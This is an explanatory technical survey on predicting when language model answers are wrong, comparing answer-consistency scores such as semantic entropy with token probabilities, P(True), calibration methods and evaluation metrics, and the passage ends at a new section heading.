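# Predicting language model errors without task knowledge: answer consistency compared with token probabilities and trained verifiers

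## What an error predictor does, and what it is allowed to know

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so a user who cannot check the answer has little basis for judging it. Intuition doesn't help much either. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people guessing whether GPT-4 would get a question right barely beat chance.

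An error predictor scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, without seeing the correct answer. Much of the literature calls this uncertainty estimation or confidence estimation, where a high confidence score means a low predicted chance of error. Some predictors ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagree. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or are trained on graded answers. Predictors that measure disagreement can work without any information about the subject of the questions. How much accuracy is lost without that information, and when the loss is acceptable, are empirical questions.

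An error predictor's score is useful only if the system acts on it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists what a system can do with a doubtful answer: withhold it, check it against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert. A system can also let the model reason for longer on doubtful questions and save computation on the rest. False alarms do more harm in some of these uses than in others. Sending a correct answer to a stronger model wastes one model call, but a physician who is sent a hundred correct answers to check is likely to stop reading the alerts.

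A predictor that compares ten answers also has to wait until the model has generated all ten. Partly for this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues limit their benchmark to "assessors", predictors that see the question but never the model's answer, so that a system can skip questions the model would fail.

### Access and task knowledge

Discussions of error prediction often run together two properties of a predictor: its access to the model and its knowledge of the task.

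A predictor's access is what it can read from the model. A black-box predictor reads only the model's output text. A predictor with more access can read token probabilities, which APIs return as logarithms called "logprobs", or hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally to produce each token.

Task knowledge is information about the questions that the builder gives the predictor. The builder may provide none, a set of graded answers from the same task (labelled examples), or hand-made features, such as a rule that errors are more likely on maths problems with many steps.

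Whether an error predictor needs more than the model's text is independent of whether it is tied to a task. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) trains a classifier on graded answers using only text, so its predictor is black-box but still tied to its task. Sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, requires access to those probabilities, but the same formula applies unchanged to law and chemistry.

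| | No task knowledge | Graded answers | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | Entropy of repeated answers, grouped by meaning | Classifier that looks up how the model did on similar questions (Mbacke and colleagues) | Number of arithmetic operations in a word problem |
| **Token probabilities** | Sequence probability | Temperature scaling: one number, fitted on graded answers, rescales the model's raw scores | Probability of only those tokens that state the dose in a medical answer |
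| **Hidden states** | Spread of the hidden states across repeated answers | Probe: a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from hidden states | Spread of the hidden states at the token that states the final number of a calculation |

The entries under hand-made features are simple examples. For the probe, Mbacke and colleagues cite a classifier that Mielke and others built in 2022.

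Some methods fall between the cells. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "gray-box" arrangement in which a second, open model supplies token probabilities for text that a closed model wrote. It adds that these probabilities are poorly calibrated when used directly, because the two models generate text differently. The survey also covers a method by Pedapati and others that varies a question or its sampling in six ways, including paraphrasing the question and shuffling its sentences, then measures how similar the answers are and feeds the similarities to a logistic regression. The steps before the regression would work on any subject, but the regression has to be trained on graded answers.

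The methods in the left-hand column are not entirely free of knowledge either, so their domain independence is a matter of degree. Grouping answers by meaning usually requires an auxiliary model that judges whether one sentence entails another, and that model's training data affects which answers it treats as the same.

### Reasons to do without task knowledge

Access is the most immediate constraint on an error predictor, and in late 2026 it was tightening. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out the logprobs settings, which return token probabilities, unless it switches off the model's reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow reasoning to be switched off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The same rule covers temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A consistency predictor can therefore still send Astra the same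 question ten times, but it cannot increase the randomness to see whether the answers differ.

xAI's *Chat Completions* reference lists logprobs as unsupported for Grok 4.20 and newer models, and the interface silently ignores requests for them. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers use Claude through OpenAI's software library also ignores the setting. That document does not cover Anthropic's native interface.

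Google introduced the feature and then withdrew it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user later reported that requests to two Gemini 3-series models had worked until that day and now returned an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and an unsigned reply called it the intended behaviour for all 3.X models. That reply is thin evidence of company policy, but it fits the error message, which gave lack of logprobs support as the reason. A predictor built on token probabilities can therefore stop working overnight. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not have this problem, since they can read everything the model computes.

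Closed access to a model is a reason to use a black-box predictor, but such a predictor may still learn from graded answers, so the connection with task independence is indirect. Sequence probability is a by-product of generating a single answer, so it takes about the least computation of any score that needs no labels. When a provider withholds it, a builder without labels must either sample repeated answers or ask the model how sure it is. Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned way of talking more than its knowledge.

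The other reasons concern the labels. A script can grade a thousand arithmetic answers against a key, but grading a thousand diagnoses takes physicians, and graders tend to be scarce in the fields where errors do the most harm. A general assistant also receives questions that nobody foresaw, so its builder cannot know which tasks to collect labels for. Labels can also become outdated when the model changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that training an assessor requires a record of each language model's own successes and failures, although an assessor that shares information across many models needs fewer new examples for each. OpenAI's guide already contains instructions for moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, and a team that did so would at least have to check whether a predictor fitted to the old model's mistakes still works on the new model's mistakes.

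Mbacke and colleagues argue that label-free scores save less labeling than they seem to. In their view, teams rarely deploy a model without first testing it on a representative set of graded questions, and anyone who relies on a label-free score has to test that score on such a set too. The labels therefore already exist, and ignoring them discards information.

This argument is hard to rebut for a company with one product and a steady stream of similar questions, but it depends on the graded answers being representative. A graded set of last year's billing questions may not help predict errors on the tax questions that customers start asking in January, and a trained predictor can fail on those without any sign that they differ from its training data. Answers used to train a predictor also can't be used to test it fairly, so the team has to divide its labels between the two. A cautious team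 with fifty graded answers might reasonably use all of them to test whether a label-free score works, but with five thousand it would be odd not to train on some.

### How to measure a predictor

Suppose a predictor flags every answer whose error score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags.

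Take a predictor with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and give it 1,000 answers of which half are wrong. It flags 350 of the 500 wrong answers and 100 of the 500 right ones, so its precision is 350/450, about 78%. Now give it 1,000 answers from a better model, which gets only 5% wrong. It flags 35 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones. Precision drops to 35/225, about 16%, although the predictor is exactly as good at telling right from wrong as before. In general, with recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of wrong answers (the base rate),

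$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Whether 16% precision is too low depends on how the predictor is used. A reviewer who reads the 225 flagged answers finds 35 errors, compared with about 11 in 225 answers picked at random. Among the 775 unflagged answers, the error rate is 1.9%, down from 5% overall. In the first case, where half the answers are wrong, precision is much higher, but 27% of the unflagged answers are still wrong.

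AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of recall against false alarm rate, and AUROC is the area beneath it. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that these two values do not depend on how many answers are wrong, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing predictors across models of different accuracy. The flag in the example, treated as a score with only two values, has an AUROC of 0.75 at both base rates.

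The example kept AUROC constant by holding recall and false alarm rate fixed while the model improved. But the errors that a better model still makes may be harder to spot, in which case AUROC falls as well.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the base rate. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and a random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of wrong answers, which is 0.5 in the first case above and 0.05 in the second. An AUPRC of 0.55 is therefore little better than random on the first set and very good on the second. AUPRC also depends on whether researchers treat wrong or right answers as the class to find, and papers differ on this. AUROC is the same either way, once the score is reversed to match.

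For a system that withholds doubtful answers, an accuracy-rejection curve is more relevant to deciding what to withhold. The system rejects the most doubtful answers first, and the curve shows the accuracy of the remainder at each rejection rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the curve to find the share of questions a system can keep while its errors stay below a fixed tolerance. In their illustration, one system has to reject 80% of the questions to meet a 20% tolerance, and another has to reject 60%.

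The area under this curve mixes two things, since an accurate model gets a large area even with a worthless predictor. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) separates them:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{predictor}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under an accuracy-rejection curve. The random curve comes from rejecting answers at random, and the oracle curve comes from rejecting every wrong answer before any right one. PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. It can also use a graded quality score instead of right-or-wrong labels, which suits summaries and translations.

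All of these measures except precision and recall at a fixed threshold look only at the order of the scores. Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_\ell$ by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

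$$\text{ECE} = \sum_\ell \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_\ell) - \text{conf}(B_\ell)\bigr|$$

A predictor can have an ECE of zero and still be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones. Mbacke and colleagues give the example of a constant score. If a model gets 70% of its answers right and the predictor assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7, all the answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so ECE is zero. But AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of answers is tied, and any threshold accepts or rejects all of them.

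The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is milder. A predictor that gives every right answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 ranks them perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but its ECE is about 0.18 with ten equal bins. A handful of graded answers would show where to put the threshold, whereas no adjustment can make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, rewards both ranking and calibration, but the constant score still does better on it here (0.21 against 0.24, where lower is better). A low ECE or Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a predictor can find errors, unless an AUROC or a PRR is reported with it.

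Ranking is also the fairer test for a predictor without task knowledge, because the entropy of a set of repeated answers is not a probability that any of them is correct. Wang and Zhang convert such scores into confidences with a formula that preserves their order. This allows a comparison but cannot guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. To guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, someone has to grade some answers from the task first, even if computing the score required no graded answers.

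## Scoring disagreement among repeated answers

A predictor that measures disagreement sends the model the same question $m$ times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. It extracts the final answer from each reply, decides which answers count as the same, and computes a score from the result. Methods differ mostly in how they decide which answers are the same, a step that is trivial for multiple-choice letters but hard for paragraphs.

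### From voting to an error score

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had language models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 replies to each question and kept the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency. One of their questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B, a Google model, answered 40 when it picked the most likely token at every step. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. Across GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

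The method was based on the hypothesis that a hard problem has many valid lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, whereas faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to lead to the same answer as each other. If so, the size of the majority should also help indicate whether its answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K correlated strongly with the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

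"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compared plain vote counting with votes weighted by the probability the model had assigned to each reply. With probabilities adjusted for length, weighted voting reached 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than plain counting, because PaLM gave its replies very similar probabilities. The experiment was about choosing an answer, not predicting errors, but it was an early hint that counting matching answers might be enough.

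### Answers that a program can count

Suppose a model answers the bike question ten times and gives 25 six times, 40 three times and 45 once. The shares $p_a$ of the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two standard measures of spread are entropy and Gini impurity:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a, \qquad G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

For the ten answers,

$$H = 0.6(0.51) + 0.3(1.20) + 0.1(2.30) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

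$$G = 1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.$$

Entropy and Gini impurity are both zero when all ten answers agree. When all ten differ, entropy is $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm), and Gini impurity is 0.9. Gini impurity is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, are different.

A simpler score is the share of answers outside the majority, here 0.4, but it ignores how the minority answers are distributed. If the four minority answers had all been different, the share would still be 0.4, but entropy would rise to 1.23 and Gini impurity to 0.60. Entropy and Gini impurity usually rank questions the same way, but they can disagree. A 5–5 split has lower entropy than a 7–1–1–1 split (0.69 compared with 0.94) but higher Gini impurity (0.50 compared with 0.48). Which ranking is better depends on whether a model is wrong more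 often when it splits evenly between two answers than when it mostly gives one answer, and this can't be determined from the formulas.

In *Diversity Measures*, Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023) proposed predicting errors with these two scores and a third based on embeddings, none of which needs token probabilities or knowledge of the subject. They tested the scores on GPT-3.5. Their version of the formulas is more complicated because they treat each answer $\mathbf{a}_i$ as a set of elements, such as the two numbers that solve a word problem. If $n_e$ of the $m$ answers contain an element $e$, they define its probability as $P(e) = n_e/m$.

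$P(e)$ then replaces $p_a$ in the formulas. When every answer has one element, the scores stay the same. With longer answers, the values of $P(e)$ can add up to more than one, so they no longer form a probability distribution. For example, if all ten answers are "3 and 7", then $P(3) = P(7) = 1$ and $G = 1 - (1 + 1) = -1$, although ten identical one-number answers give $G = 0$.

The negative sign distorts the ranking when questions have answers of different lengths. If all answers had the same length, it would be harmless, since only the order of the scores matters for discrimination. If half the answers are "3 and 7" and half are "3 and 8", $G$ is $-0.5$, so the predictor rates this question as safer than one on which the model gave the same single number ten times. Entropy avoids this error (it is 0.69 for the mixed answers and 0 for the unanimous ones), but it also loses information about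 which elements occurred together. Treating the whole set as one answer and counting identical sets avoids both problems, but gives no credit for partial agreement. The project's web page, Syracuse University's *Diversity Measures*, describes the approach as well suited to prompts whose responses can be viewed as answer sets, which leaves out most prose.

Their third score applies to text that does not break into elements, or to cases where the reasoning counts as part of the answer. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, a point in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. The score is the mean distance of the $m$ points from their average, the centroid $\mathbf{c}$:

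$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\bigl(\text{embed}(\mathbf{a}_i), \mathbf{c}\bigr)$$

Unlike entropy, this score depends on how far apart the answers are. If the six majority answers lie at 0 on a line, the three others at 1 and the single stray answer at 2, the centroid is 0.5 and the mean distance from it is 0.6. Moving the stray answer to 12 raises the mean distance to 2.1 but leaves entropy at 0.90. This sensitivity helps when distance in the embedding space tracks real disagreement. It does harm with numbers, because a good embedding model for sentences may place "12" and "−12" very close together. Ngu and colleagues used the centroid score with Sentence-BERT embeddings to choose between prompts. The score did poorly on algebra problems, and they suggest that the way the model embeds numbers is the likely reason.

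### Answers in free text

A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris" once and "It's Paris" the next time. A program that requires an exact match counts these as two answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that this penalizes paraphrases too heavily. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) addressed the problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* by introducing semantic entropy, a method that groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups.

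Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. An entailment model checks both directions. This is a small language model trained to label one text as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards another. It reads the question together with each answer, since "Paris" alone is not a statement and implies nothing. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' illustrations, the model answering the question gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two into a group with a probability of 0.9 reduces the entropy to 0.33.

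That illustration uses sequence probabilities, so the original form of semantic entropy was not a black-box method. The black-box form, which Wang and Zhang use in their benchmark, replaces these probabilities with counts. If $n_k$ of the $m$ answers fall into group $k$, the group's probability is $n_k/m$. Ten answers in groups of six, three and one then have a semantic entropy of 0.90, as in the bike example. The formula is the same, but the answers are grouped by an entailment model instead of by string comparison.

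The accuracy of the groups depends on that model. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that its equivalence judgements were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages of text. Grouping also treats answers as either equivalent or not, although their meanings can partly overlap. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, to which the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are related but not equivalent. Entailment judgements can also be inconsistent with one another. The model may judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C.

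Lin and colleagues instead keep the degrees of similarity between answers. They treat each answer as a node in a graph and connect every pair with a weight between 0 and 1. One option for the weight is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It takes little compute but is crude, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" score 0.8. Another option is the entailment model's probability that one answer implies the other, averaged over the two directions. This worked best in their experiments.

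From the matrix of weights $W$ they compute several scores. The simplest to interpret is the degree score, the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

If every weight is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the weights sum to $36 + 9 + 1 = 46$ and the score is 0.54. This equals the Gini impurity of the same split, so the degree score is in effect a Gini impurity that allows for partial agreement.

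Another score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix derived from $W$ that describes how the graph falls into clusters:

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

When every weight is 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, this score equals the number of groups, so it is 3 for both a 6–3–1 split and an 8–1–1 split. With intermediate weights, it acts as a continuous count of meanings. A third score, eccentricity, uses the graph to assign coordinates to the answers and measures how far they lie from their centre. It is similar to the centroid score but does not need a separate embedding model.

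The graph can also be used to score individual answers. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so all ten answers get the same 0.90, whether or not they belong to the majority. Lin and colleagues define the confidence of answer $j$ as its average similarity to all $m$ answers, including itself. In the 6–3–1 case, this is 0.6 for each majority answer, 0.3 for each answer in the group of three and 0.1 for the remaining answer. A system that shows the user its first reply, whichever group that reply belongs to, should use this kind of score.

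Longer texts need yet another treatment, because a biography can have nineteen correct sentences and one invented date. SelfCheckGPT, as Wang and Zhang describe it, scores every sentence of the reply separately. An entailment model compares sentence $o$ with each of $m$ other sampled replies $y_i$, and the score is the average probability of a contradiction:

$$U(o) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_{\text{contradict}}(y_i, o)}{p_{\text{contradict}}(y_i, o) + p_{\text{entail}}(y_i, o)}$$

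If three of five sampled replies contradict the date with a probability of 0.9, and the other two support it with a contradiction probability of 0.1, the sentence scores the average, 0.58. The formula leaves out the neutral label. When a reply does not mention the date, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both small and their ratio may be close to arbitrary, yet it gets the same weight in the average as a clear contradiction.

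Bouchard and colleagues use only scores from entailment models to compare a single sentence or claim with a whole reply. They consider embedding similarity and exact match unsuitable because these are meant for texts of similar length.

### Rewording the question, or asking for a confidence

All the scores so far come from repeating an identical prompt. A model may give the same answer ten times and still change it when a user phrases the question differently. Perturbation methods test for this. Wang and Zhang describe SPUQ, which can paraphrase the question, insert meaningless tokens, rewrite the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's question) or change the temperature. It compares the answer $y_0$ to the original question $x_0$ with the answers $y_i$ to the altered versions $x_i$:

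$$C = \frac{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two embeddings. The weights $s(x_0, x_i)$ reduce the influence of paraphrases that changed the meaning of the original question, since a different answer may be correct for them. Rewording the question can also add variation to the answers when a provider does not let users raise the temperature. However, a poor paraphrase can produce disagreement on a question that the model answers reliably.

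The other black-box signal is verbalized confidence, the model's statement of how likely its answer is to be correct. The simplest method is to prompt the model for reasoning, an answer and a number between 0 and 100. Wang and Zhang describe variants that elicit several candidate answers with a probability for each. In one variant, the probabilities must sum to one and include an option for "none of the above", so a reply might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of these 0.15. Another approach uses a table or a second model to convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into a score (perhaps 0.3).

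A confidence score can combine agreement among repeated answers with the model's judgment of its own answer. BSDetector, for example, prompts the model to rate its answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, converts the rating to 1, 0 or 0.5, and adds 30% of that value to 70% of a consistency score.

### Task knowledge in the parser and the equivalence rule

None of these formulas depends on the subject of the questions, which is why Ngu and colleagues call their measures domain-independent. But someone has to supply the list of answers and a rule for when two of them match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their parser, the code that extracts the final answer, depends on the task. It takes the first number after the words "The answer is" for arithmetic, and the full string after those words for commonsense questions. The models mostly followed this format because the worked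 examples in their prompts ended the same way.

A parser that is too strict for the task counts equivalent answers as different. If a model answers a probability question correctly ten times, writing "0.5" six times and "1/2" four times, a string comparison gives an entropy of 0.67 and a Gini impurity of 0.48. The predictor would treat these ten correct answers as almost as doubtful as the 6–3–1 split. A parser that is too loose hides real disagreement. Rounding to whole numbers merges 0.5 and 0.9, and ignoring units merges 5 milligrams and 5 micrograms.

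An entailment model avoids a hand-written rule, but it brings in task knowledge through its training data. Ngu and colleagues rejected entailment models partly because they thought semantic understanding was often domain-specific. The same objection applies to their own centroid score, which uses Sentence-BERT, another trained model. The accuracy figures of 92.7% and 95.5% come from trivia and from conversations about short passages, so they are weak evidence that the same entailment model can distinguish two legal holdings or two reaction mechanisms.

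Task knowledge can also enter through the choice of sampling temperature, though less obviously. At a temperature of zero the replies barely vary, and Lin and colleagues point out that all their scores become useless. At a very high temperature the replies may disagree even on questions the model normally gets right. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, Ngu and colleagues tried five values from 0.3 to 0.9, and Wang and Zhang fixed it at 1.0. Wang and colleagues found voting robust to this choice, but voting only requires the right answer to be the most common, whereas an error score depends on how far ahead the most common answer is. Kuhn and colleagues report that the temperature can affect semantic entropy considerably. Finding the best temperature for a new task requires graded answers, as does other tuning. Lin and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions in each run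 to tune their scores' free parameters, and Wang and Zhang set aside 50.

This knowledge is still much easier to obtain than a training set. It mostly concerns the form of the answers, so a programmer who cannot solve any of the problems can write the parser after reading twenty replies. Comparing answers is hardest for a general assistant, which may receive an equation, a recipe request and a multiple-choice question within a minute. No single parser handles all three, so the builder must either detect the type of question first or accept the errors of a general entailment model.

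### The cost in model calls

The main expense is the repeated answers themselves. The table lists what each method needs for one question, with $m$ repeated answers.

| Method | Calls to the language model | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or Gini impurity of extracted answers | $m$ | Parsing only |
| Distance to the centroid | $m$ | $m$ embeddings |
| Black-box semantic entropy | $m$ | Up to $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, each checked in both directions |
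| Similarity graph with entailment | $m$ | All $m(m-1)/2$ pairs in both directions |
| SelfCheckGPT | $m + 1$ | One entailment check per sentence and sampled reply |
| Perturbed prompts | $m + 1$, plus any calls to write the paraphrases | Embeddings of prompts and answers |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | None |

If the system returns the majority answer, one of the $m$ calls would have been needed anyway. Wang and Zhang instead use a separate call, at a temperature of 0.1, to generate the answer they evaluate, so five samples require six calls. Sending the requests in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the cost, and a model that reasons at length before answering has to generate new reasoning for every sample.

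Comparing the answers takes much less computation than generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but computing semantic entropy only requires comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group, so sorting the ten answers into three groups takes at most 24 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that their entailment model checks a pair in less time than the main model takes to generate one token.

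Estimates of how many samples are needed vary. Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit of voting from 5 or 10 samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough for semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues normally used 20, but got useful scores from 3 with LLaMA on TriviaQA.

Scores that count groups produce many ties when the sample is small. Five answers can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so entropy can take only seven values. Three answers can split in only three ways, and ten in 42. When many questions share a score, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among them. Scores built on continuous similarities produce fewer ties, which may give them an advantage at five samples even if they are no better at detecting differences in meaning.

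## Token probabilities, task features and trained verifiers

A model's token probabilities give a finer error score than agreement among repeated answers, and they require only one answer. Methods that also use graded answers or knowledge of the task can catch some errors that the model repeats every time, but they take more work to set up.

### The probability of an answer

To generate a token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ gives its sequence probability:

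$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This product can separate cases that usually get the same consistency score. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.99, ten samples all agree about 90% of the time, compared with 99% of the time at a probability of 0.999. Both cases usually get a perfect score, although the model is ten times as likely to give a different answer in the first.

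However, sequence probability belongs to one string, and the same answer can take many forms. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Suppose a model asked for a price assigns 0.30 to "10 cents", 0.25 to "$0.10", 0.20 to "ten cents", 0.15 to "a dime" and 0.10 to the wrong answer, "5 cents". It puts 90% of its probability on the correct meaning, but the most likely string has only 0.30. Asked for a year, the same model assigns 0.55 to "1912" and 0.45 to "1915". Sequence probability ranks the year as the safer answer, even though the model's probability is split almost evenly between two years. Grouping repeated answers by meaning would reverse this ranking.

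The number of tokens also affects the score. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.73, and twenty give 0.12, so a full sentence scores much lower than a bare answer with the same content. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Perplexity is the same quantity with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

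$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Both answers now have a perplexity of 1.11, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.9. But averaging can hide a single doubtful token. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.3 has an average of 0.93, so it ranks above the three-token answer even though the date is the only part that matters.

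Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because each answer is one letter. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Among the LLaMA and Mistral models tested, the probability of the chosen letter predicted errors better in the more accurate models. When the models answered in their own words, perplexity was generally a poor predictor and did not improve with accuracy in the same way.

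The probability of a final answer can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer is conditioned on that reasoning. If the model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it may copy the resulting wrong number into its conclusion with a probability close to 1. Ten separate attempts may reveal the mistake, because some of them will probably avoid it.

### P(True)

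*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) proposed avoiding the wording problem by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the first option. Kapoor and colleagues divide it by the combined probability of both options, so 0.60 for true and 0.20 for false gives a score of 0.75. "10 cents" and "$0.10" can both score 0.9, because the model judges each answer separately instead of splitting probability between the two wordings.

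P(True) can in principle flag an answer that the model gives every time, which agreement cannot do. Checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one, so the model may detect a mistake that it made when answering. But the same model generates and assesses the answer, so the same error may affect both steps. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the models had more trouble classifying their own answers than those of smaller models.

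Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples from the same dataset improved its calibration and, to a lesser extent, its AUROC. Those examples need correct true-or-false labels, so this version of P(True) requires task knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried listing five sampled answers in the prompt before asking the model about one of them. This lets the model consider disagreement without a formula for measuring it. The list helped considerably on short answers and less on code and written-out maths solutions, but producing it takes most of the computation that repeated sampling requires. If a provider withholds token probabilities, Kapoor and colleagues note that sampling can approximate them. For P(True), this means asking the true-or-false question several times and counting the replies.

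### Temperature scaling and other recalibration

An overconfident model might report an average confidence of 0.95 while getting 75% of its answers right. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the simplest of the methods it tested and often the most effective. It divides the model's raw scores, or logits, $g_i$ by a number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

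$$p_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau)}$$

If four answer options have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option has a probability of 0.83 at temperature $\tau = 1$ and 0.51 at $\tau = 2.5$. It remains the top option at any temperature. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but here the temperature is applied after the model has answered, so it changes only the reported confidence.

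Choosing $\tau$ requires graded examples. The usual method is to choose the value that maximizes the likelihood of the correct options. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes the simpler criterion of adjusting $\tau$ until the average confidence equals the share of correct answers. For the overconfident model above, this means raising $\tau$ until the average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

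*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes temperature scaling as a one-parameter extension of Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a score. Fitting such a curve to the entropy of repeated answers converts the entropy into an estimated probability of error. Platt scaling of entropy and temperature scaling of P(True) both keep the scores in the same order, so neither helps detect errors that the original score missed.

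It is less clear how closely the correction is tied to one task. Kadavath and colleagues studied a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. The model's confidence was badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In this case the distortion seems to have come mostly from the model's training, so a temperature fitted with labels from one task might have worked for the others. They cautioned that more intensive training could distort confidence in ways that no temperature can correct.

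### Features of the question

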